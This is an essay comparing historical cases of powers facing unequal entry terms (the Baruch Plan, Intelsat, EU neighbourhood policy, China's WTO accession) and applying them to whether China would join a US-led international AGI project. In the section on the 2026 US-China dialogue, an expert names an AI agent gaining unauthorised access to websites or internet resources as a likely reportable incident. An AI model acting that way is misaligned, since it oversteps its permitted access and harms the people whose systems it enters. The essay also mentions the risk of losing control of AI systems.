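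Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied to Baruch five days later by proposing the reverse order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. He insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances", according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press. He also wanted each nation to punish violators inside its own borders, according to another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*. He objected to how the Americans had presented their terms, saying in *Atomic Energy Control* that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or have no convention at all.

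The complaint about the order of steps had merit. Halfway through Baruch's process, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and handed over its plants while the United States still had its bombs. If the process had stopped there, the Soviet Union would have lost its chance to build a bomb and received nothing in return. But Gromyko's order created the same problem for the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building theirs. Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Bulgaria and North Macedonia are in the same kind of deadlock over a much smaller matter.

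Soviet leaders worked hard on how their refusal of the Baruch Plan looked. The historian David Holloway describes their cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Molotov meanwhile condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly.

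On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated that the plan violated the UN Charter (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The Soviet veto stopped the plan in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

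Unfair terms explain little of the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The American ambassador in Moscow suspected as much at the time. In a June 1946 telegram (Smith 1946, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*), he called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and a bid for moral leadership. Smith was hardly neutral, but the Soviet documents mostly support his view.

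But the objections were more than an excuse. Delegates from other countries privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, and they had a point, since no UN vote could have punished a great power without a war. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his own bombs. If Stalin thought that, the promise to give them up in stages was worth almost nothing to him, and politer wording or a friendlier voting rule would not have made it worth more.

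### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members contributed capital and paid for their use of the system. In return they received satellite service, a share of the earnings and access to technical information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

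No other country had yet launched a communications satellite, so the United States largely set the terms. Comsat, a company Congress had created in 1962, was the dominant participant in the talks, according to *International Satellite Communications and the Law*. The United States got about 60% of the votes, but important decisions needed a larger majority. The agreements were interim, and the American government promised to renegotiate them so that its partners would sign quickly on terms that favoured the United States.

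The founders also invited the Soviet Union. Votes depended on how much a country invested in the system and used it, so the Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of them against 61% for the United States, according to the CIA's declassified memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972). The Soviet vote could have changed a result only if the other votes had come within half a point of the required majority.

Soviet officials objected to Intelsat's voting rules. They also saw its aim of being the single global commercial satellite system as hostile to networks such as their own Molniya satellites. Their third objection was that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which excluded East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China.

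The Soviet Union then founded a rival to Intelsat, called Intersputnik. It proposed the organization to its allies in April 1967 and presented the plan to the United Nations in August 1968, with "one nation - one vote" as the main attraction. Almost at once it invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the sponsors. The members signed the final agreement in November 1971. By May 1972 Intersputnik had nine members, all communist, and a prototype satellite under test, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites.

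The equality was mostly formal. Intersputnik had its seat in Moscow, and only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites, so the CIA expected the Soviets to decide all major policy. CIA analysts had reason to belittle a competitor, but they were writing in secret for their own government, and nobody disputed that the Soviet Union owned the rockets. Soviet leaders evidently accepted unequal power in an organisation where they held most of it.

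The Soviets also had little to gain from Intelsat. The Soviet bloc had few international calls to carry, Molniya's orbits covered the northern hemisphere well, and a separate system improved military communications in Eastern Europe.

Even so, the complaint about rank seems to have had some independent effect. By 1972 Soviet officials had stopped denouncing Intelsat and were asking how non-members could use its system commercially. Under a new agreement on the emergency link between Moscow and Washington, the Soviet Union would build a ground station to work with Intelsat's satellites. The drafters worded the agreement so that the Soviet government would not have to deal formally with Intelsat. The CIA concluded that American power inside the organisation ruled out Soviet membership but not cooperation. A government that cared only about the service would have had less reason to avoid formal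 dealings, although membership would also have meant investing capital and endorsing the idea of a single system.

The American promise to renegotiate Intelsat's terms did not bring the Soviet Union in either. The Soviet Union sent an observer to the conference that began the renegotiation in 1969. The final agreements gave every country one vote in two of Intelsat's bodies, but the board that made the main decisions kept weighted voting. Cooperation grew in the 1980s, and some expected this to lead to Soviet membership, but the Soviet Union had still not joined when *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat* was written.

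### Russia and the EU's neighbourhood policy

In 2003 the European Commission proposed a policy for countries that would border the enlarged EU. The EU would offer them money and closer trade and political ties if they reformed and brought their laws closer to its own, but it did not promise them membership. Günter Verheugen, the enlargement commissioner, presented the policy in Moscow that October, in *Address given by Günter Verheugen on the enlargement of the EU* (2003). The EU adopted it as the European Neighbourhood Policy in May 2004.

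Commission officials designed the European Neighbourhood Policy without involving the neighbours. Alexander Sergounin surveyed Russian opinion of it in a chapter of *Wider Europe* (Tassinari, Joenniemi and Jakobsen, 2006). He writes that Russians saw almost no room to help set the agenda and thought the EU assumed that its neighbours would simply accept its rules. They also did not understand why Russia should get the same treatment as Moldova or Morocco, when its dealings with the EU were so much larger.

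Russia had already taken this position in 1999, when Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, handed the EU a strategy paper. In it, Russia claimed the freedom of a "world power" to decide its own domestic and foreign policies, according to Adomeit (2011), in *Russia and its Near Neighbourhood*. Russia also opposed any "special relations" between the EU and individual former Soviet republics that harmed Russian interests. Moshes is more sympathetic to Russia's concern with rank, writing that it understandably preferred to be an active player in the region rather than an object of EU policy.

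Russia politely declined to join the EU's neighbourhood policy in 2004 and asked for a relationship of its own. It got one in the form of four "common spaces", covering the economy, internal security, external security, and research, education and culture. The two sides had agreed on the idea in May 2003 and adopted detailed "road maps" two years later. Stewart describes the spaces as a response to Russia's decision to stay out. Russia still joined the fund that paid for the neighbourhood policy.

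Russia was less successful elsewhere. Its diplomats wanted to meet all 25 EU members together in a new joint council, apparently to take part in the EU's internal discussions rather than negotiate with it from outside, according to Emerson, Kobrinskaya and Rumer (2004), in *Russia and the West*. The EU insisted on sending a team of three. Russia also sent a list of 14 complaints about enlargement and threatened not to extend its agreement with the EU to the ten new members. The EU's foreign ministers refused to link the complaints to the extension, and Russia signed the extension in late April 2004, days before the enlargement.

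It is hard to say how much of Russia's refusal came from pride rather than interest. The economic road map began with bringing Russian and EU rules closer together, which is roughly what the EU asked of Moldova. The Russian government accepted similar content once the EU presented it as an agreement between equals, so status seems to have mattered.

But the road maps bound Russia to very little. Adomeit found that they had many vague objectives and no clear priorities or deadlines, and Sergounin reports that Russian experts made the same complaint. The EU dropped both the label and the conditions, so Russia's acceptance may show only that it was willing to sign something nobody would enforce.

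Russia's plans for its neighbours explain its refusal more simply. According to Emerson and colleagues, a deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Chizhov, demanded a strategic partnership while also aiming to reintegrate the former Soviet area, and criticised the EU for seeking closer ties with Ukraine and Moldova. *Deepening the Wider Europe* likewise describes Russia as wanting a bilateral relationship and a free hand in its "near abroad". Moscow would have disliked a policy that drew Ukraine towards EU law even if the EU had given Russia a special chapter in it.

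Russia's application to the WTO is a useful comparison because it dates from the same years. Existing members had written the rules, and they pressed Russia on its import tariffs, its banking sector and its cheap domestic gas. Russian politicians resented this, especially the demand on gas, but the government kept negotiating, and Russia joined in August 2012 after 19 years. As a member it had a vote, the rules also bound the EU and the United States, and it could still pursue its aims in Ukraine. So the Russian government could accept rules that others had written when the rest of the bargain suited it.

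### China and the World Trade Organization

China had made the same choice 11 years earlier, on harsher terms. In July 1986 it asked to return to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, and it joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. Membership offered reliable access to foreign markets and the right to challenge other countries' trade barriers before WTO panels.

A new WTO member negotiates its entry terms with the existing members, who, as in the EU, have most of the bargaining power. China had to accept the general rules, open its markets and negotiate separately with each member that asked. Its talks with the United States mattered most. It also accepted special obligations, most of which did not apply to other members, in its Protocol of Accession and the attached report.

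| What other members could do | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Limit imports of Chinese textiles and clothing | End of 2008 |
| Review China's compliance with its commitments every year | After eight years, with a final review in the tenth |
| Restrict a sudden rise in any Chinese import under an easier test than usual | December 2013 |
| Disregard Chinese prices when deciding whether goods were unfairly cheap | December 2016, though members dispute what ended |
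| Challenge Chinese taxes on exports, except those on 84 listed products | No end date |

The clause on prices, often called the non-market-economy clause, caused the longest quarrel. Countries may put extra duties on "dumped" goods, which exporters sell abroad for less than at home. A Chinese factory that sells a chair for $80 in China and $82 abroad is not dumping. But if investigators decide that state control has distorted Chinese prices, they can use the price in another country instead of the Chinese price. If the chair sells for $120 there, they find that the factory is dumping by $38, or 46% of the export price, and can set a duty of that size.

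Chinese negotiators had asked for the easier terms given to developing countries, and they got some of them. On farm subsidies, the two sides settled on a ceiling of 8.5%, between the 5% for developed countries and the 10% for developing ones. But the political reaction at home was severe. In April 1999 the prime minister, Zhu Rongji, offered large concessions in Washington, but President Clinton declined to close the deal. American officials then published a list of what Zhu had offered, and critics in Beijing accused him of selling out the country. In May, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the United States called a mistake, and China broke off the talks.

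In November 1999, China signed an agreement with the United States on joining the World Trade Organization, despite its resentment that year. This suggests that resentment alone is not enough to make a large power refuse.

China gained a lot by joining the WTO, and staying out was risky. Chinese goods already faced normal tariffs in the United States, but the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could try to stop him. In 2000 Congress voted to make it permanent once China joined. China's goods exports then rose from about $270 billion in 2001 to $1.2 trillion in 2007, though other factors contributed, including foreign investment that had begun earlier. Zhu also wanted to reform state companies, and terms that looked imposed from outside helped him against officials who did not.

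China took its complaints to the WTO's judges and lost several important cases. In 2009 the United States used the special rule on import surges to put a 35% duty on Chinese tyres, and the panel and the appeal judges both upheld it. When China taxed and limited exports of raw materials and rare earths, it argued that these measures protected the environment and scarce resources. The appeal judges ruled that the general exceptions in the trade rules could not excuse the export taxes, because China's protocol did not provide for using them that way. China complied and removed its duties and quotas on rare earths in 2015, despite the lasting inequality that most other members remain free to tax their exports.

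China won a case against the EU in 2011 over duties on screws and bolts. The appeal judges remarked that the clause on prices would expire in 2016. On 12 December 2016, the day after the 15-year limit passed, China filed cases against both the EU and the United States, which were still disregarding Chinese prices.

After 15 years, the protocol ended the subparagraph that let importers ignore Chinese prices if producers could not show that market conditions prevailed in their industry, but it kept the rest of the clause. China said that nothing remained to justify special treatment, while the EU and the United States said that the remaining words still allowed it. China's reading seems more natural, since it would be strange to negotiate a 15-year limit that changed nothing.

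In December 2017 the EU dropped its list of non-market economies for WTO members and changed its law to let investigators disregard prices in any country with "significant distortions". The Commission's first report on such distortions, published the same month, was about China. An EU candidate would recognise the pattern of one condition expiring and another taking its place. China suspended its case against the EU in 2019, reportedly after a draft ruling had gone mostly against it, and let the case lapse a year later. It has stayed in the WTO throughout.

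### Comparing the four

| Case | Outside option | Gain from accepting | End date for unequal terms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Its own bomb, already under way | Large only if the United States kept its promise | None | Refused and offered a counter-plan |
| Intelsat | Its own satellites | Small | A promise to renegotiate | Stayed out, built a rival, later used the service |
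| Neighbourhood policy | Its existing trade and agreement with the EU | Small | None | Refused and got a separate arrangement |
| WTO | Trade with less certain access | Large | Most terms, after 7 to 15 years | Joined, then litigated |

China, the only power that accepted, differed from those that refused in nearly every respect. It had a weaker alternative to accepting, the surest large gain and the clearest end dates, so the table can't be used to tell which of these persuaded it. China also gained the right to sue, which it had lacked, whereas Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up a veto it already had.

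The cases offer slight evidence that the size of the gain matters more than whether the terms have an end date. The promise to renegotiate Intelsat did not attract the Soviet Union, which had little to gain from it, while China accepted a permanent limit on export taxes. An end date may still make strict terms easier to defend at home, but it creates a grievance if the two sides interpret it differently, as China and its trading partners did in 2016.

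The complaint of unfairness seems to have affected the form of these countries' dealings more than their decisions about whether to join. It shaped Stalin's public proposals, kept the Soviet government from dealing formally with an organisation whose satellites it used, and led to a separate title for Russia's ties with the EU. The three refusals differ from those of players in the bargaining experiments who gave up money rather than accept an unfair split, because none of the three clearly left the country worse off in its own leaders' view.

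That judgement is weaker than it looks, because the best evidence of what leaders expected to gain is often the choice they made. If the Soviet Union had joined Intelsat, it would be easy to find reasons why the gain was large. The sources are also uneven: Stalin's own cables for 1946, an outsider's analysis for Intelsat, and mostly public statements for Russia and China, whose leaders had good reason to present a calculation as a matter of principle, or the reverse.

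Four selected cases cannot show how often large powers refuse unequal terms. These are well known partly because they ended in conflict, while quiet acceptances get less attention. Some have already attracted writers on technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) looked for lessons in the years around the Baruch Plan, and Forethought looked for them in Intelsat. All three refusals came from Moscow, so they may reflect one state's habits rather than those of large powers in general, although Moscow's entry to the WTO counts against that.

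In all four cases, the country that faced the terms was weaker in the field concerned than the power that wrote them. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1946, and China's economy was about an eighth the size of America's in 2001. China's economy had grown to about 60% the size of America's by 2016, when it filed its complaints over the clause on prices, but it had already been a WTO member for 15 years.

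## Would a peer rival accept graded entry to an AI project?

China is closer to being America's equal in AI than it was in trade when it joined the WTO. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the United States still leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments are not discussing a joint project to build advanced AI, but researchers have drafted plans for several, some detailed enough to show what a late entrant would have to accept. Nobody has offered China entry to one, so we can only infer its response from its official position, its conduct and the earlier cases.

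### What the proposals offer a latecomer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most or all of the work people do. Countries that signed up would stop everyone else from training a model with more than a set number of calculations. The suggested limit was 10²⁴, which today's leading models far exceed.

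China could have been a founder of this consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States and China championing it together, perhaps basing it at a neutral site such as Singapore, and promising early on that every other country could join. They wanted "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research", so a country that joined later would accept the ban at once and share the benefits but might never see the research. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and the machines that make the chips. The paper does not address whether any of this is politically feasible.

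Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat suggests that a few allied countries negotiate first and get full access to the technology, and that a wider group could join later with more limited access. The report argues that a small group agrees faster and that laws on military technology restrict what governments may share with a larger one. It also says that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

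Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but it is concrete enough to test. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries the plan counts as essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). It would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because the United States presumably wouldn't accept that. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

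| Position | What the country must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, not in good standing | Nothing | No AI-related trade |
| Outside, in good standing | Train no model above 10²⁷ calculations without permission, and attack no member | Use of some models, trade in AI products, a small share of profits, promises to respect its sovereignty |
| Non-founding member | Accept the project's rules and invest | Also votes, more profit and the right to buy advanced chips |
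| Founder | Belong to the original nine | Also part of the encrypted models, and access to switches that shut down the data centres |

This is graded entry with the top grade missing, since the draft has no procedure for a later member to become a founder.

Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Non-founding members could buy 23%, and the remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone, but the draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including amending the treaty, judging whether a country is in good standing, and refusing an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules.

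Together the founders would hold 67%, just over two-thirds, so they could make any of these decisions without outside votes. If China bought everything on offer to non-founders, it would have 23%, plus about 1% from the shares set aside for all countries, well short of the third it would need to block a major decision.

Other proposals include China from the start. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China are the first members of a governing council, and each independently checks the other's compliance. The agreement would halt the most advanced work rather than share it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a joint global project as one way to end such a halt. It warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become very powerful relative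 to any single signatory. But in this sequence, the rival would have helped write the rules before there was a project to enter.

### China's position on equal participation

China set out its official position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and an action plan of 2025. According to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the international body that China has since founded, both documents stress openness, equality, respect for sovereignty, mutual benefit and development. The study contrasts this approach, in which a country belongs because it is a sovereign state, whatever its values, with that of western groups that make shared values a condition of membership.

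Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, reports that President Xi Jinping gave a speech the next day comparing AI to a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others. InfoCom discusses these remarks alongside American limits on chip exports.

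A project in which nine founders could outvote everyone else conflicts with this position. But a government's stated principles don't reliably predict what it will accept. China accepted unequal terms in the WTO, some for 15 years, because it expected to gain a great deal. WAICO also promotes cooperation and governance and does not build frontier AI (the most capable models), so China gives up little by opening it to everyone. The Soviet Union similarly offered its partners equal votes in a satellite system that only it could launch.

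WAICO probably makes late entry to an American-led project harder for China's leaders to defend at home. They have told 28 other countries that equality is the basis of AI governance, so they would have to explain why they had accepted unequal terms.

### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

The United States and China already have one joint arrangement on AI, and neither had to accept the other's text to get it. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a dialogue on AI within their trade consultations for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a day later China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Apart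 from the name, the two versions nearly match. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to use its own.

Experts told VOA that they expected the agreement to set up a system for reporting incidents to each other, rather than technical cooperation or wide-ranging rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell the other side.

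Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November he also expected an exchange of practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though it is unclear what these are. The account in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

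Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Analysts thought the new curbs and the shifting politics in Washington would test the truce between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). A joint project would ask China to rely on an American promise of future access to technology, when the United States has just reduced that access during a friendly period. American officials justify the chip controls as a matter of national security, and they would hardly share more with a rival they trust so little.

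### The four charges in project terms

Each of the EU candidates' complaints has a counterpart in the project drafts.

The safety rules would be the project's equivalent of the EU's acquis. Under the 2026 plan, a two-thirds vote would settle which company builds the AI and what limits apply to its "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave. The founders would have made the early choices before China joined, so China would have to live with a system that might do much of the world's work according to principles China had no part in writing. The draft partly addresses this worry by saying the limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

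Capability thresholds would change, just as the acquis does. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their computing limit over time, and the 2026 plan lets the project change its own limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ calculations, and better methods then let developers reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing. The project would have to cut the limit to 10²⁶ to keep its effect the same. A Chinese laboratory planning to use 5 × 10²⁶ calculations would then need permission for a run that required none when China joined.

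The condition would not really have become stricter, but officials in Beijing could not easily confirm this. They would have to trust the founders' estimate of how much the methods had improved, and the founders would have a stake in that estimate.

Inspection would also be uneven. Every member, including the founders, would need the project's approval to train a large model outside it and would have to accept oversight. But the most powerful models would be inside the project, where only the founders would hold the shutdown switches and parts of the encrypted weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. China would have a seat on the board if it supplied more than 1% of the investment, which would give it some information but no independent check.

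The United States could also veto promotion alone, because it holds 52% of the vote and promotion needs a two-thirds majority. No other founder could block a decision alone. China would therefore face one veto instead of the EU's 27, but that veto would belong to its main competitor. The treaty would also write in the double standard, because the founders could turn away an applicant that met every published condition.

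Both the 2023 and the 2026 proposals for a joint AI project would deliberately make life worse for countries that stay out, by cutting them off from chips or from AI-related trade. This is a threat, whereas the EU mostly just withholds benefits from countries that don't join, so "imposed" would describe the project's terms more accurately than it describes the EU's.

However, the 2026 plan penalizes countries that keep training very large models, not those that merely decline to join. A ban on dangerous training also does little good if the strongest competitor is exempt, so the founders would have a safety reason for the penalty as well as a selfish one.

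### When would joining pay?

The rule for a candidate government also works for a rival once it includes the outside option. *B* is again the value of full membership, and *p* is the government's estimate of its chance of getting it. The rival has to spend *c* on meeting the conditions first, and it loses *s* in status by entering on terms that others wrote. Its outside option, *O*, is what it expects to achieve alone. It joins if

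*p* × *B* − *c* − *s* > *O*, or equivalently *p* > (*O* + *c* + *s*) / *B*.

Suppose that *B* is 100, *c* is 20, *s* is 10 and *O* is 40. Then *p* must exceed (40 + 20 + 10) / 100, or 0.7. A small state with the same costs but an outside option worth only 5 would join if *p* exceeded 0.35, so it can tolerate about twice as much doubt about the founders' promise. This may partly explain why Balkan governments complain for years but remain candidates.

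The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see which changes matter.

| Change to the rival's position | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Status cost falls from 10 to 0 | 0.60 |
| Outside option rises from 40 to 60 | 0.90 |
| Outside option rises from 40 to 70 | No promise is enough |
| Rival keeps benefits worth 30 even if the founders never promote it | 0.57 |
| Rival loses a further 50 if they never promote it, because of what it has disclosed | 0.80 |

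The simple rule assumes that a rival left at a lower grade gets nothing, so the last two rows need a longer formula. If the rival would keep benefits worth 30 at the lower grade, it receives 100 with probability *p* and 30 otherwise, and the condition becomes 100*p* + 30(1 − *p*) − 30 > 40. If it would instead lose 50 through disclosure, the condition is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 30 > 40.

In this example, courtesy alone changes little, since removing the whole status cost lowers the required trust by only 0.1. But that result depends on setting the status cost, *s*, at 10. If it were 40, the rival would refuse even if it were certain of promotion, and changing the form of the offer might then determine whether it accepts. The large powers' conduct in the earlier cases fits a modest status cost, but the evidence is weak.

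The founders can also influence *O*. If chip controls cut it from 40 to 20, the rival needs a *p* of only 0.5 to join. But the same controls give the rival a reason to trust the founders less. If its estimate of *p* drops from 0.6 to 0.4, it refuses with or without the controls, and the founders have lost goodwill without getting the rival to join. November's chip rules could have both effects.

Fear of accidents might lower *O* more effectively than sanctions, without causing the same resentment. If China's leaders came to think that racing alone carried a serious risk of losing control of their AI systems, their outside option might be worth 10 instead of 40, and a *p* above 0.4 would be enough. Xi's repeated remarks about human control are consistent with some such concern, but a government would also make them for diplomatic reasons.

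Forethought argues that countries would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close, because they would risk losing all their power if someone else built it first. That belief would make membership more valuable, but also make trusting the wrong partner more dangerous.

At the present level of trust, a Chinese government would probably not put *p* anywhere near 0.7 for a project on the 2026 terms, where the top grade is closed and the United States can refuse any change. This is an inference, and it could be wrong if China's own programme ran into serious trouble. The rule also assumes that a government has one set of numbers, but military, economic and party officials would value each item differently.

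### Where the comparison with the EU fails

The most important difference from EU candidates is that the rival can build alone, and its refusal would harm the founders too. If China refused, it would keep developing AI, perhaps faster, and the founders would have to race or fall behind. They would lack the go-it-alone power Gruber describes. The rival therefore has bargaining power that no candidate has had, and we should expect it to ask for a share in writing the rules rather than longer transition periods.

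A rival would also have much less time to move through the grades. Montenegro is in its 15th year of talks, but candidates can expect the EU to still exist when they finish. A joint AI project might make its decisive choices within a few years, and a country still on the second grade would miss them. The 2026 draft has a version of the Intelsat promise to renegotiate, but sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. A government that thinks AGI will decide the balance of power could renegotiate only after the balance had shifted.

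A candidate that reforms its courts keeps the improvement even if the EU turns it away, but a rival that reveals where its data centres are, how it trains its models or what its weights contain can't withdraw the information. The founders have the same problem when they let a rival see their research. Stalin and Truman faced this problem in 1946, over uranium deposits and bombs. EU accession has few steps that are hard to reverse, apart from constitutional amendments and name changes, which have caused some of its worst disputes.

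The EU's best defence of its fixed rules is that they rest on old bargains among its members. The founders of an AI project could not use this defence, because the project has no established body of law yet. If they drew up the rules among themselves and then called them non-negotiable, they would be repeating what the European Community's six founding members did with fisheries in 1970.

This last difference favours agreement, because it is far easier to let a rival help write new rules than to rewrite rules that 27 countries already rely on.

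### Terms that could answer the charges

Joint drafting would answer the complaint that others fix the rules, and it would mainly reduce the loss of status, but it is slow. According to Forethought, American officials decided within a month of the 1962 satellite law to keep the UN out of the talks, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would deliberately delay them. They reached an interim agreement with a small group of allies two years later. China's entry to the WTO took 15 years.

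A rival that is behind also has a reason to prolong the drafting while it catches up, and its negotiators would learn which dangers worry the founders most. The allies could reduce these risks by drafting only a few subjects jointly with the rival, such as the training limit, inspection and promotion, and settling the rest themselves.

Equal inspection would let the rival check the founders' data centres on the same terms as they check its own. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still competing in weapons. They carried out a joint experiment to develop and test ways of measuring nuclear explosions by their seismic waves, so that each could check that the other was obeying a 1974 treaty.

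The precedent also shows how long this can take, since that treaty entered into force only in 1990. Seismometers detect an explosion from far away, but a large training run looks much like other heavy computer use, so inspectors would probably need to get closer. An inspector inside a data centre might steal weights or learn valuable methods. Founders could reduce this risk by letting inspectors count chips and measure power use without seeing the models, but this would miss some violations, especially as developers learn to do more with less computing.

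Each side could also open the same number of sites on the same day, then do the same with more sensitive sites. Neither would have to take a large, irreversible step before the other did.

Fixed criteria and dates would protect the rival against later changes to the conditions. Suppose the treaty said that a country becomes a full member three years after it joins if it has passed six inspections. The rival could plan around that, and its *p* would rise because refusing it full membership would openly breach the treaty. But fixed terms would be less safe. A number that made sense when the parties signed could be far too lenient two years later, and a country might pass all six inspections while hiding the work that matters.

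A better compromise might be for the treaty to fix the method for changing a limit, but not the limit itself. It could say that any new limit must follow a published formula, apply to founders on the same day as to other members, and not undo a grade that a country has already earned. These rules would slow the project somewhat in an emergency, so it would also need a short-term power to halt a dangerous run anywhere, including one of its own.

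A neutral assessor would answer the charge of double standards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives the example of the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, which has 187 member states and more than 330 monitoring facilities. But the test ban has never entered into force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it, so a trusted assessor does not guarantee a working treaty.

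An AI assessor would be harder to staff, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies it would judge. It would also be a third place from which secrets could leak. It would raise *p* only if its findings had consequences, and the Commission's recommendations on Turkey and North Macedonia often had none.

That is why majority decisions on promotion matter most. If the rival's promotion needs American agreement, its *p* can never be higher than its trust in whoever is president. Requiring only a majority would not help under the 2026 voting shares. The United States would have to accept less than a third of the votes, or the treaty would have to reverse the default, so that promotion took effect when the assessor reported that the rival had met the conditions, unless two-thirds of the votes opposed it. Under that rule, the nine founders could still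 refuse together with their 67%, but the United States could not refuse alone.

This term carries the greatest security risk of the five, probably more than Washington would accept. The United States, having supplied most of the technology, could have to share it with its main competitor on the word of outside inspectors and a few allies. Forethought gives the United States its 52% because it doubts that America would join otherwise. So although this term would do the most to persuade the rival, it is also the most likely to drive away the United States.

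A partial version would decide the early grades by majority vote and keep the American veto for the last one. The rival would get chips, profits and equal inspection without depending on a single government, and the example above suggests that such benefits could lower the trust it needs from 0.7 to less than 0.6. The rival would still have no assurance about the final step, which is also the main weakness of the Commission's 2026 plan for the EU.

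None of these terms worsens the rival's outside option. If *O* is 70 or more in the example, even a perfect set of promises would not be enough, and the founders would have given up secrecy and speed for an agreement that was never possible.

### The case for going ahead without consent

Some of the founders might conclude from this that they should not try to admit the rival, and there are good arguments for a project of allies alone. In Forethought's view, a group of democratic countries can agree sooner than a global body, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and avoids deadlock in the UN Security Council. A coalition is also less likely than a single country to turn into a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks.

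Forethought also expects the project to gain a lead over its competitors by pooling resources. The lead would let the project slow down or pause for a few months during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI.

Security is also a reason not to admit a peer rival. A reader who commented on Forethought's Intelsat report thought that a multinational project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this might be enough to rule the project out. Every extra member makes leaks more likely, and a peer rival has the strongest motive to take secrets and the skill to use them.

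How long the allies could pause depends on the size of their lead. If they are six months ahead, they can pause for less than six months before the rival catches up. If McGuire is right that China is close, the pause could be short. Funding training runs three or ten times larger than companies would attempt might widen the gap, but it would also alarm the rival and speed up the development that the pause is meant to control. Forethought lists racing or conflict with an excluded China as a disadvantage of its own proposal compared with a UN project.

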